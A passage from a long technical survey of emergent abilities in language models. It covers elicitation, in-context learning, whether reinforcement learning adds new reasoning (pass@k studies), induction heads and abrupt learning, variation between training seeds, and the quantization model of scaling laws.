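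The less demanding versions generally gave better results, and the gap tended to be larger in smaller models. This relationship with size was statistically significant for three of the four abilities. The exception was a set of trick questions, on which larger models strongly tended toward the tempting wrong answer. In the Pythia family, though, the gap hardly changed with size on several tasks. Hu and Frank found the same pattern over time in OLMo, a model with 7 billion weights, where the less demanding tests revealed abilities earlier in training.

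The grammar and word-prediction results are the most convincing, because these models were trained to assign probabilities to text. The reasoning results are harder to interpret. When a model chooses from a list, it doesn't have to write an answer, but it can also choose correctly only by ruling out the alternatives.

### Examples in the prompt

Solved examples in a prompt reduce these extra demands because they show the task and the expected form of the answer. *In-context learning* is a model's ability to learn a task from such examples without changing its weights. *Instruction tuning* is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, which makes a model more likely to follow a plain request.

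Sheng Lu and colleagues argued at the 2024 ACL computational linguistics conference that most claimed emergent abilities are really in-context learning. To separate the effects of examples, instruction tuning and chain-of-thought prompting, they tested models from the GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon families on 22 tasks, with and without examples in the prompt, and compared instruction-tuned models with untuned ones. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, the models did only slightly better than guessing without examples, except on a quiz about Hindu mythology, which relies on memory, and a test of grammar with made-up words. Lu and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning improves scores in general but does not produce real reasoning.

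Removing the examples may have taken away either a lesson in a new skill or a cue about which existing skill to use. For addition, the cue seems much more likely. A few solved sums can show that a plus sign means addition, but they can hardly teach a model to add three-digit numbers. If the model then adds correctly, most of the ability must already be in its weights. The experiments are therefore good evidence that these models needed help to show their abilities, but weaker evidence that they lacked them.

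The survey objects that newer models have made the study outdated, citing Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 96.4% on the school maths problems in GSM8K and the 87.7% that OpenAI's o3 scored on a set of doctoral-level science questions. These scores show that conclusions about the models of 2023 should not be applied to their successors, but they don't refute the argument about causes. The newer models had much more training after pretraining, and a high score alone doesn't show how much each stage contributed.

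In-context learning may itself be an emergent ability as Wei and colleagues defined the term. The survey describes it as depending on scale, but the definition also requires that nobody could have predicted it from smaller models. If it qualifies, Lu and colleagues have replaced dozens of unexplained abilities with one. That would be progress, because researchers can study one ability much more closely and have already linked this one to particular attention patterns. They would still have to explain why it appears.

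A single general ability also can't explain all the results. The GPT-3 version with 6.7 billion weights, when given solved examples in the prompt, solved more than a fifth of the word puzzles but under 1% of the three-digit additions. It could evidently learn from examples, so it must have lacked something specific to addition.

### Steering an image model

Hidden abilities are easiest to demonstrate when researchers control all of a model's training data. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small models to draw coloured circles in 32-pixel-wide images from a description of colour and size. The training set contained 2,048 pictures each of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles. The test was to draw a small blue circle, which was not in the training set.

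For a long time, the models responded with something close to one of the familiar combinations. After about 8,000 training steps, some of the five runs began to produce small blue circles almost every time. Other runs never learned to produce them on request.

Park and colleagues then tried two ways of steering checkpoints from earlier in training. They added or subtracted the part of the model's internal representation that stood for a concept such as blue, or they exaggerated the request by asking for a stronger blue than any in the training descriptions. Both methods produced small blue circles in all five runs from about step 6,000.

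Steering probably draws on an ability the model already has, rather than supplying it as a powerful probe might work out the Othello board on its own. The same interventions fail on earlier checkpoints, and two quite different methods start to work at about the same step. The researchers also put a fully trained model's component for reading descriptions into earlier checkpoints, and this began to work at about the same point. Between steps 6,000 and 8,000, the successful models therefore seem to have been learning mainly to connect a description to something they could already draw.

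An ability can also stay hidden even after long training. In one experiment, the training set consisted of photographs of celebrities and included no women wearing hats. Steering began to make the model produce such images at around 500,000 steps, but ordinary requests still failed after 2 million.

Poor elicitation explains why the small blue circles appeared late, but not why they appeared suddenly, because even under steering the model learned the ability within a short stretch of training. Park and colleagues contrast this sudden change with grokking, where internal measures improve gradually before the score jumps. They tested small models on simple concepts, and they hypothesize that their findings extend to generative models in general.

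### What reinforcement learning rewards

Reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before they answer, raise the question in a more practical form. Developers usually train them with *reinforcement learning* on problems whose answers a program can check. The model makes several attempts at a problem, the program rewards the ones that end in the right answer, and training makes the rewarded text more probable. A widely used method called GRPO gives attempt *i* the weight

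Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ)/σ,

where Rᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that group of attempts. If two of eight attempts are right, μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43. Each right attempt gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, so training moves the model towards the right ones. But if all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem.

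Since reinforcement learning of this kind needs at least occasional successes, it might only make a *base model* (the model before this training) more reliable at things it can already do. Researchers test this with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, this is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time therefore has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

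*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared how base models and versions of them trained with reinforcement learning performed on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and then overtook them. On the maths benchmark Minerva, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version with 128 attempts each. In another experiment, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

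To see how both can happen, suppose a base model solves each of two problems 1% of the time, and training raises its success rate to 90% on one and lowers it to zero on the other. Average accuracy on one attempt rises from 1% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from 92% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning adds no new reasoning and narrows the range of problems a model can solve. But they found that a model trained by *distillation*, in which it learns from solutions written by a stronger model, beat its base model at every number of attempts. The distilled model had apparently gained something that repeated sampling from the base model could not find.

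### The replies

A model given a thousand attempts at a problem can reach the right numerical answer by bad reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt as successful only if another language model judged both the reasoning and the answer to be correct. Under this rule, a trained model with 32 billion weights outperformed its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

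Lucky guesses probably explain some of the base models' success, but not all of it. Yue and colleagues read their base model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25. They also saw the base model overtake the trained one in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely because a program has to pass a whole set of tests. But the evidence from programming is mixed, since Wen and colleagues cite another team's trained model that kept its lead on a newer programming benchmark.

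The outcome also depends on the training that comes before reinforcement learning. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), the researchers first trained some models on correct solutions to the training questions. Reinforcement learning then improved these models' single-attempt accuracy but slightly lowered their pass@32. When the researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to a checkpoint from pretraining, both measures rose. Training on the solutions had probably already taught the models most of what they could otherwise have discovered through reinforcement learning. Still, 32 attempts are too few to rule out that the original checkpoint would have caught up with its reinforcement-trained version after a thousand.

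### Ring-Zero

Most of these experiments used models with at most 32 billion weights. In *Ring-Zero* (July 2026), Tang, Cao and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model with a trillion weights, of which 63 billion are active for any one token. This training used no solutions written by people.

Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while single-attempt accuracy kept climbing. Tang and colleagues call these phases discovery and sharpening, and suggest that the two sides of the dispute were describing different stages of one process. However, their result differs from the steady fall in pass@256 that Yue and colleagues saw.

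It is less clear that the early phase created new abilities. The pretrained model rarely wrote out its steps, and the researchers raised the limit on answer length from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens over the first stage. Some of the early gain could have come from learning to write long solutions and having room to finish them. Tang and colleagues describe the discovered patterns as having been "dormant", which sounds more like drawing out existing abilities than creating new ones. They also call pretrained knowledge a "rigid upper bound" on what reinforcement learning can achieve, but a plateau in one run could equally reflect its training problems or the length limit.

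Size made a large difference. On the 2024 problems from AIME, a contest for strong secondary-school students, the trillion-weight model reached 89.1% after 3,600 training steps, while a related model with 104 billion weights reached only 71.7% after 5,200. The smaller model organised its reasoning steps clearly and checked its own work only when trained with a specially designed reward, whereas the larger one began to do so without it. This meets at least half of the 2022 definition of an emergent ability, but a comparison of two sizes can't show whether the change between them is abrupt or predictable.

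### Where the gain comes from

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards when always choosing the most probable next token. With random sampling, the model could solve each of the 29 within 64 attempts even before that training, and its average success rate on a single attempt was 23.5%.

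*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) is a broader comparison of 20 publicly released models that splits each model's gain into three parts. *Finishing* is giving an answer before the token limit, *reliability* is being right more often once finished, and *reach* is solving problems that the starting model finished but got wrong in all eight attempts. Problems that only the starting model could solve are subtracted from reach. With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82% of the change in scores. When the starting models had enough tokens to finish, most of the gain came from reliability. Reach never added more than 2.1 percentage points on any of the four test sets. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and only about five held up when resampled or read.

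All 20 models started from models that could already reason at length, many of which had learned to do so through distillation. Reinforcement learning may have had little new to add, so Yang's results are better evidence about current practice than about what reinforcement learning could do for a raw pretrained model.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, started from a raw pretrained model, Qwen3-4B-Base. Reinforcement learning had raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers let the base model write solutions, but wherever its first choice of token differed from the trained model's, they used the trained model's token. These substitutions made up only about 4% of the text, yet they raised accuracy to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning.

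The trained model nearly always began with the word "Alright". Making the base model start with that word, with no further intervention, raised its accuracy to 13.2%. The word contains no mathematical information, so about a third of the gain from training must have come from ability that the base model already had but did not use.

The rest is harder to classify. When Zhang and colleagues kept the opening word but inserted the base model's own first choices at the later points of disagreement, accuracy reached only 14.7%. A method that exaggerates the base model's existing preferences brought no consistent gain on these problems either. The trained model was therefore making some decisions that the base model would usually get wrong. Those decisions could still be essential to solving the problems, even though the base model wrote 96% of the text.

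### When the base model never succeeds

The sharpest test is a task that the base model can't do even though it can do each part. Results conflict. Yuan and colleagues reported in 2025 that models that had learned the functions f and g separately could learn to compute f(g(x)) through reinforcement learning. *OMEGA* (2025), a study of mathematical problems, found that training on separate skills seldom carried over to problems that combined them, and that accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had seen examples of two-part problems learned to solve problems with three to five parts through reinforcement learning, but models that had the individual skills and had seen no combined examples did not improve.

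*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers a plausible way to reconcile these results. The effect of reinforcement learning depends on whether the model knows the parts of a task and whether it ever produces a complete solution during training. If it knows the parts and often produces complete solutions, reinforcement learning makes success more reliable. If it knows the parts but never produces a complete solution, every attempt gets zero reward and it learns nothing. In Qu's experiments with three small models, some checkpoints carried out every part reliably and still failed to improve for this reason. A modest number of worked examples combining the parts led to occasional successes, after which reinforcement learning brought large gains. If the model lacks the parts, it needs other training first. This fits a controlled experiment in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and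 RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), where adding an intermediate training stage beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on hard, unfamiliar tasks, with the same total computation.

On this view, whether reinforcement learning creates abilities depends on the base model. It also depends on how many attempts the model is allowed. Ordinary sampling gives almost any text some probability, so a base model could write nearly any correct solution given unlimited attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on numbers of attempts that would be feasible in practice.

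When the number of attempts is realistically limited, making existing skills more reliable can give a model a new ability. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a base model has a 10% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others. It solves the whole problem about once in ten billion attempts. If reinforcement learning on easier problems raises the chance for each step to 90%, the model succeeds about 35% of the time. The training would have taught it no new steps, but nobody sampling from the base model would ever have seen a complete solution.

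## Abrupt learning and differences between training runs

A model can't solve a ten-step problem until it can do every step. Similarly, if a skill needs several components inside a network, improving one of them during training may bring almost no benefit until the others are in place. *Abrupt learning* is a long period of little progress on a skill followed by rapid improvement within a short part of training. In grokking, a network masters its training problems long before it improves on new ones, whereas in abrupt learning it does badly even on its training data until the rapid improvement.

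### Induction heads

The best-studied case is the copying of repeated text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) traces it to pairs of attention heads in different layers. The earlier head marks each token with the token just before it. The later head, called the *induction head*, uses these marks to find what followed the current token last time, and makes that continuation more probable. Suppose a story mentions "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs" again. The earlier head has already marked "Dursley" as coming after "Mrs", so the induction head can attend to "Dursley" and copy it. This works for any pair of tokens, even in a random sequence.

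Neither head helps much alone. Without the marks, the second head could find the earlier "Mrs" but not the word after it. The marks help with copying only if the second head is there to use them.

Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformers during training. In models with at least two layers, induction heads formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, which is 1% or 2% of the way through for the large models. In the same period, the models suddenly became better at using earlier text, as measured by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a passage than at the 50th. This difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and then stayed there, in models of very different sizes. A difference of 0.4 means that a model typically gives the correct 500th token about one and a half times the probability it gives the correct 50th.

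The change was large enough to leave a visible bump in the overall loss, where most new skills don't show up. Some predictions got worse. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the models got better at completing "The Dursleys" but worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because they now predicted that "Dursley" would follow "Mrs", as it had earlier in the text.

One-layer models never showed the jump, as expected if it requires two attention heads in different layers. To test this, Olsson and colleagues altered the attention mechanism so that any head could combine information about a token with information about the one before it, which is the first head's function. One-layer models then learned to use earlier text, and deeper models learned to do so sooner. In small models made only of attention heads, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the benefit from context.

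The evidence for large models is only correlational and comes from as few as 15 checkpoints. The researchers suggest that the window may instead be when a model first learns to combine its layers, which would allow other mechanisms to form at the same time.

The figure of 2.5 billion tokens also varies with the training setup. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that when induction heads form depends on how often pairs of tokens repeat in the training text, the length of the passages and the number of passages per training step. With more passages per step, the heads form after fewer steps but more tokens. In a simplified setting, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues found that the training time needed for the heads to form grows with the square of the passage length (*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, 2025).

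### Why parts that multiply produce a jump

A small calculation shows how smooth training can produce a sudden result. Suppose the strength of a skill is the product of three numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, which all start at 0.1, and the loss is ½(1 − *abc*)². Gradient descent, the usual training method, then changes *a* at a rate proportional to

(1 − *abc*) × *bc*.

This rate is about 0.01 at the start, because raising *a* barely changes the product while *b* and *c* are small. When all three numbers have reached 0.5, the rate is 0.22, or 22 times as fast. With very small training steps, about 85% of the time the numbers take to rise from 0.1 to 0.9 passes before they reach 0.5, where the product is still only 0.125. In the remaining 15%, the product rises to 0.73. If *b* and *c* had been 1 from the beginning, *a* would have risen quickly at first, with no early plateau, and then levelled off.

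Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, used a model of this type to explain induction heads. The plateau occurs near a *saddle point*, where the loss is almost flat even though better settings exist. Barez and colleagues describe a broader theory in which training passes near one saddle point after another, but note that nobody has fully established this for realistic transformers.

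Singh and colleagues tested the idea on two-layer transformers. Each prompt showed two handwritten characters with arbitrary labels, followed by a third character that matched one of them, and the transformer had to give the third character's label. It soon learned to output one of the two labels in the prompt, which made it right half the time. After a long plateau, its accuracy rose to 99.99%.

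The researchers then trained the network again while holding some of its activations at the correct values throughout, which they call *clamping*. They identified three things the network has to learn: marking each label with the character before it, matching the new character to those marks, and copying the label to the output. When the researchers supplied the first two, the network learned to copy along a smooth curve without a plateau. When they supplied the first and third, it learned to match almost as smoothly. Using more kinds of character slowed the matching, using more labels slowed the copying, and either change delayed the jump.

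Barez and colleagues attribute the jump in these experiments to the combined effect of many heads that each improve gradually, but this seems to be the less important part of the explanation. The contributions of the eight heads in the second layer did add up, and the strongest head alone got about 98% of problems right, as did the other seven without it. But when Singh and colleagues trained the network with only one of the eight, it still learned abruptly, though somewhat later. The jump therefore requires parts that depend on each other, but not many heads.

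Models can also learn what looks like one skill in two stages. Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, trained transformers on several sequences of numbers that interrupt one another, each with its own label. When a label reappears, the model has to resume the right sequence. It can predict the first number only by using the label, but for the second it can also use the first number to work out which sequence has resumed. The models learned to predict the second number much earlier in training than the first, using a separate circuit. Daniels and colleagues found a similar gap between the first and second words of translations in checkpoints of the language model OLMo. A test that required the whole answer would have shown only the later change.

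### When Pythia models learn to copy

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for sudden changes in ordinary language models. They used the Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights. Each size had ten training runs with different seeds, and each run had a checkpoint every 1,000 steps for most of training, up to step 143,000.

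Each test was a single prompt with one correct next token. In the main test, the prompt was a string of digits followed by the same string without its last digit, which the model had to supply. In the other tests, the model had to complete a word that had appeared earlier, continue a numbered list, or predict "Mary" rather than "John" at the end of a sentence in which John gives something away.

Baherwani and colleagues counted an ability as having emerged in a run if the correct token was the most probable one at the final checkpoint. The *point of emergence* is the earliest step *t* at which

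argmax p_t(y | x) = y*,

where x is the prompt, y* is the correct next token and p_t(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to token y after *t* steps. ("Argmax" means the token with the highest probability.) The researchers checked that models did not lose an ability once they had it, which allowed them to find the point by repeatedly halving the range of checkpoints.

All ten runs with 160 million weights and all ten with 410 million learned to copy the string. Some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned earlier on average, but runs of the same size learned at very different times. In a typical run, the probability of the correct token stayed tiny and then shot up between one checkpoint and the next.

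To find the cause, Baherwani and colleagues compared the checkpoints just before and just after the jump. An attention head's pattern determines how much the head draws from each earlier token. The head also determines what information to pass on, but the researchers copied only the patterns from the later checkpoint into the earlier one. They tried one head at a time and ranked the heads by how much each raised the probability of the correct token. Copying the top 16 patterns together recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints, so the earlier model could now do the task. Copying fewer patterns had less effect. For the string of digits, the important heads included one that attended to the previous token and one that copied, much like the pair in an induction circuit.

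The experiment is good evidence that attention was the bottleneck. The earlier model could already use the right information once its attention pointed there, which resembles the hidden drawing ability Park and colleagues brought out by steering. However, the researchers moved the ability forward by only one checkpoint, or at most 0.7% of the training run. They also chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt they used for the final test, so some improvement was almost guaranteed.

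A further check by Baherwani and colleagues partly addresses this second doubt. For the 410-million-weight models, they repeated the selection with several copying prompts and compared the resulting sets of heads. On average, two sets shared 23% of the heads that appeared in either, compared with about 5% for randomly chosen sets. In one run, though, the overlap was barely above chance.

Baherwani and colleagues also found that the point of emergence varies slightly between prompts for the same task, so a test with hundreds of prompts would probably show a somewhat more gradual rise than any single prompt does. A graph of probability can also hide early progress, because an increase from 0.0001 to 0.01 is a hundredfold improvement but barely shows on a scale from 0 to 1. The jumps are real changes in the models' answers, but the models may already be improving during the stretches before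 them that look flat.

### A puzzle with a known solution

In natural language, nobody knows in advance which attention pattern a model should learn. Baherwani and colleagues therefore designed a task with a known answer, which they call a sparse linear map. The input is a row of 16 random bits, and the output is another row of 16. Each output bit is the *parity* of three particular input bits, meaning that it is 1 if an odd number of the three are 1, and 0 otherwise. In symbols, the output is

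Ax mod 2,

where x is the input and A is a table of zeros and ones with three ones in each row. The table stays fixed throughout training, and the model has to discover it from examples. (Rule 150 among the cellular automata is the special case where the three bits are neighbours.)

Suppose one output bit depends on input bits 2, 5 and 11. A model that uses only bits 2 and 5 is still right only half the time, because bit 11 reverses the answer half the time. Finding two of the three bits therefore improves accuracy no more than finding none, so training has very little to guide it toward the right set among the 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16.

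A one-layer transformer with eight attention heads learned this task in a series of drops separated by plateaus. Each drop came when the model learned one row of A. At one drop, two heads that had spread their attention almost evenly over the input shifted it to the three correct bits. Models with different seeds learned the rows in different orders and at different times.

The researchers then added a constant multiple of A to the model's attention scores, which drew each head towards the correct bits. The plateaus disappeared, and the model learned the task smoothly and almost at once. When each output depended on eight bits, the unaided model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while the aided one finished in under 1,000. The aided model only had to learn to compute the parity of bits it was already attending to, so most of the plateau must have been time spent finding the right bits.

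The difficulty also varied roughly as it would if the models were searching through possible sets of input bits. With 32 input bits, models failed to learn within 10,000 steps unless each output depended on just one bit or on all 32. There are only 32 ways to choose one bit and one way to choose all 32, but about 600 million ways to choose 16.

A second task used cellular automata with four colours, in which a cell's next colour depends on three neighbouring cells. The model was given several successive rows and had to infer which of 256 rules applied. Longer rows produced longer plateaus, although the rule was no more complicated. With 512 cells per row, models made no progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers steered attention to the three relevant cells, the plateau lasted about 100 steps, regardless of row length.

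More attention heads helped in both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suspect that each head searches independently, so having more heads makes it likelier that one will find the pattern early. This could explain why larger Pythia models learn to copy earlier, though those models also differ in other ways. Adding layers did harm on the linear map, where models with eight or twelve layers failed but a single-layer model succeeded. How hard a pattern is to find also depends on the design of the network as well as the task. MLP-Mixer, which learns a fixed way of mixing positions and has no attention heads, learned the linear map about ten times faster than a transformer but did worse on the automata.

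Baherwani and colleagues acknowledge that their language models all had fewer than a billion weights and that their tests were simple. In both artificial tasks, the right pattern depends only on position, whereas an induction head has to find a token by its content, which may be a different kind of search.

### Results in two clusters

If luck affects when a model learns a skill, it also affects whether the model has learned it by the time training ends. Published comparisons of model sizes usually include one training run per size, so they can't separate the effect of size from that of luck. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) trained small transformers with 200 different random seeds at each size. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, writing the answer backwards and using hints to keep track of the digits, and were then tested on 40-digit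 numbers.

At many model sizes, the results fell into two clusters. Some models had learned a method that worked on longer numbers, others mostly failed, and fewer were in between. As the models grew, the share of successful runs and the average score of those runs rose gradually, but the most common score across all runs jumped from low to high at a particular size.

Suppose, for example, that successful runs score 0.9 and failed runs score 0, and that the chance of success is 0.3 for a smaller model and 0.7 for a larger one. The mean score then rises from 0.27 to 0.63 between the two sizes, while the most common score jumps from 0 to 0.9. A researcher who trains one model of each size has a 49% chance of seeing only the larger one succeed, which looks like an emergent ability. There is a 42% chance that both succeed or both fail, which looks as if size made no difference, and a 9% chance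 that only the smaller one succeeds.

By choosing different seeds, Zhao and colleagues could produce curves from the same experiment ranging from a nearly straight line to a sharp jump. On a counting task with 250 seeds per model size, the mean score fell and then rose again as the models got wider. The average among successful runs improved throughout, so the dip came entirely from a change in the share of runs that succeeded.

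The results still formed two clusters when the researchers scored the addition models by a continuous measure, the highest loss on any single digit of an answer, averaged over all the problems. On this measure, a small change in a model's probabilities can't turn a failure into a success, so strict scoring doesn't explain the clusters.

Size did impose one sharp limit. In networks eight heads wide, successful runs appeared quite suddenly at three layers, and no one-layer model, however wide, learned to count beyond the lengths in its training data. Most runs succeeded only at sizes well above this limit, so someone who trained one model per size would probably have put the threshold too high.

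### Retraining part of a language model

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues used a cheaper substitute. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, reset the weights in the last attention layer and the output stage to random values, and retrained the whole model on a mix of news text and MMLU exam questions. They did this 80 times with different random values.

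When 5% of the training data consisted of exam questions, most of the smaller models scored close to zero on MMLU. At 10%, one cluster of them stayed near zero and another scored 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 models scored around chance or higher. With the larger model, all runs already scored 25% or more when exam questions made up 10% of the data.

The clusters persisted when the researchers measured the loss on the answers, and a statistical test rejected a single cluster (p < 0.001). The models' ordinary training losses, by contrast, were spread smoothly around a single peak. Two runs can therefore have similar training loss, the measure developers usually watch, and still differ in whether they can answer the exam questions.

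A score near zero is far below the 25% that guessing would produce, so these models were failing to answer with a letter. The clusters mainly separate runs that relearned the format of the test from runs that did not. They are much weaker evidence about whether a model acquires its knowledge of physics or law by chance. The method also leaves most of the pretrained weights in place, so fully independent runs could vary more or less than these did.

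A grammar experiment shows that a model from a failed training run may have learned something else instead. Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn statements into questions by moving a verb to the front. In simple sentences, moving the first auxiliary verb gives the same result as moving the main auxiliary. The test used sentences like "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where only moving the main auxiliary gives correct English. With the right mixture of training sentences, most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored zero because they consistently moved the first auxiliary. Three-layer models mostly scored around 70%, applying neither rule consistently. The larger models' scores formed two clusters because these models could follow a rule, and chance influenced which one they learned.

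### Is training chaotic?

In chaotic systems such as billiards, small differences grow exponentially. Training also amplifies small differences, but not necessarily exponentially.

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained a 20-layer network to classify small photographs. At a chosen point in training, they copied the network, changed the copy's weights slightly, and trained both versions on the same images in the same order. They then measured the *barrier* between the two trained networks, which is how much the loss rises along a straight line from one set of weights to the other. If there is no barrier, averaging their weights does not raise the loss.

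Changing a single weight at the start was enough to create a barrier. The same small changes had much less effect after 0.5% of training. Halfway through, changes had to be about a tenth as large as the initial weights to matter. Kwok and colleagues also tried matching up the neurons of the two networks, in case the networks differed only in the order of their neurons, but the barrier remained. The networks seem to have learned somewhat different functions, though their overall performance was similar.

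Neither the barrier nor the distance between the two sets of weights grew exponentially during training, so this is not chaos in the strict sense, despite the paper's title. Training became more stable when the step size was increased more slowly at the start and when the network was wider and shallower, but the sensitivity remained.

Pretrained models are usually far more stable when developers train them further. But more pretraining does not always increase stability. Kwok and colleagues found cases in which later checkpoints of two language models, BERT and OLMo, were more sensitive to small changes than earlier ones.

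True exponential growth does occur under some conditions. The *learning rate* sets how far the weights move at each training step. *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa, 2025) illustrates its effect with a single weight *w* and the loss *w*⁴/4 − *w*²/2, which is lowest at *w* = 1 and *w* = −1. Near either minimum, each step multiplies the weight's distance from it by 1 − 2η, where η is the learning rate. If η is 0.1, the distance shrinks by a fifth at every step. If η is 1.2, the factor is −1.4, so the weight overshoots and ends up farther away. At still higher rates, its path can become fully chaotic.

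They then trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, using all the training images at every step so that nothing was random. To measure chaos, they estimated the *Lyapunov exponent* λ, which is positive when the gap between two nearby runs grows like e^(λt) over time *t*. At a learning rate of 10, λ was about 0.68 per training step, so the gap almost doubled at each step. It grew this way for about 30 steps and then levelled off. At low learning rates, such as 0.01, the gap did not grow exponentially.

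The networks learned fastest at a learning rate of about 7.5, where nearly every starting point led to chaotic behaviour early in training. *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026) restates this result and adds that training becomes unstable when the rate is too high. A little chaos may help a network explore more settings before it converges.

Training can be chaotic for a while when the learning rate is unusually high, but the photograph experiment shows that it can be very sensitive without being chaotic. The distinction matters less for predicting a particular run, because two almost identical networks can still reach different outcomes even when the difference between them grows more slowly, as long as it grows for enough steps. Neither experiment involved pretraining a large language model from scratch, and results from a small digit classifier at high learning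 rates are a poor guide to that.

### What stays the same

Most of the Pythia runs that Baherwani and colleagues tested come from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which found the runs very similar. The project trained 45 new models to go with five existing ones. Changing the seed changed both the starting weights and the way the training text was shuffled and divided into passages. Even so, models of the same size had similar average accuracy on standard tests. Across all sizes, accuracy began to improve at around step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens, close to the point where Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form. Information about grammar and meaning also developed inside the models on much the same schedule.

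Only two of the 50 runs were exceptions. Both were runs of models with 410 million weights, and both had spikes in their loss.

The models agreed much less about individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 if two models always choose the same answer and 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance. Kappa between runs with different seeds peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000 and then settled at about 0.5. On a four-option test where the models choose each option equally often, a kappa of 0.5 would mean that two models choose the same answer about 62% of the time.

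This explains how the same collection of runs can look both orderly and random. Averaging over many questions removes most of the luck, because one run is ahead on some questions and behind on others. Baherwani and colleagues used single prompts, so luck did not average out. The clusters that Zhao and colleagues found are harder to reconcile with orderly averages, because whole test scores fell into two groups. This probably happened because all the questions in those tests depended on one thing that a run had either learned or missed, such as the format of an exam answer or the rule for which verb to move.

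## How small skills combine

A model could learn thousands of skills abruptly, each at a different time, while its loss falls smoothly, because each skill accounts for only a small part of the loss. Conversely, if a task requires several skills at once, steady progress on each of them can produce a sudden improvement on the task.

### Adding up many jumps

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, use the first effect to explain scaling laws. They assume that predicting text depends on a long list of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call *quanta*, and that a model has either learned a quantum or not. Models learn the most useful quanta first, where usefulness means how often predictions depend on them. The theory also assumes that these frequencies follow a power law, so the k-th quantum matters for a share

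p_k = k^−(α+1) / Z

of all predictions. Here α is a positive constant and Z makes the shares add up to 1.

Suppose the average loss on predictions that depend on a given quantum is b before the model learns it and a afterwards. A model with the first n quanta then has a loss of a, plus an extra b − a on every prediction that depends on a later quantum:

L_n = a + (b − a)(p_{n+1} + p_{n+2} + …).

For large n, the sum in brackets is close to the area under the curve k^−(α+1)/Z beyond n, which is n^−α/(αZ). The remaining loss, L_n − a, is therefore proportional to n^−α. If α is 0.5, increasing the number of quanta from 100 to 10,000 cuts the remaining loss tenfold.

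The formula also implies that learning one more quantum after the first n removes about α/n of the remaining loss. With α at 0.5, this is 0.5% after the first 100 quanta and 0.005% after the first 10,000, far too little to see on a graph. The first few quanta reduce the loss much more, which fits the visible bump that induction heads leave in the loss early in training.

To turn this into a scaling law for model size, Michaud and colleagues assume every quantum takes up the same number of weights. The number of quanta then grows in proportion to N, the number of weights, and the remaining loss falls as N^−α. For data, they assume a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn each quantum. A training set of D examples contains D·p_n examples of the n-th quantum, so the number of quanta learned grows as D^(1/(α+1)) and the remaining loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). With α at 0.5, making the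 model 100 times as large reduces the remaining loss by a factor of 10, while using 100 times as much data reduces it by a factor of 4.6.

### From parity tasks to Pythia

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on an artificial problem made of 500 tasks. Each input specified one task and included 100 random bits. The answer was the parity of three of those bits, with a different set of three for each task. Task frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4. The researchers trained networks of 10 to 500 neurons on 10,000 to 5 million examples. Individual tasks went from unsolved to solved at a particular network size or amount of data, roughly in order from most to least frequent, while the average loss fell approximately as a power law.

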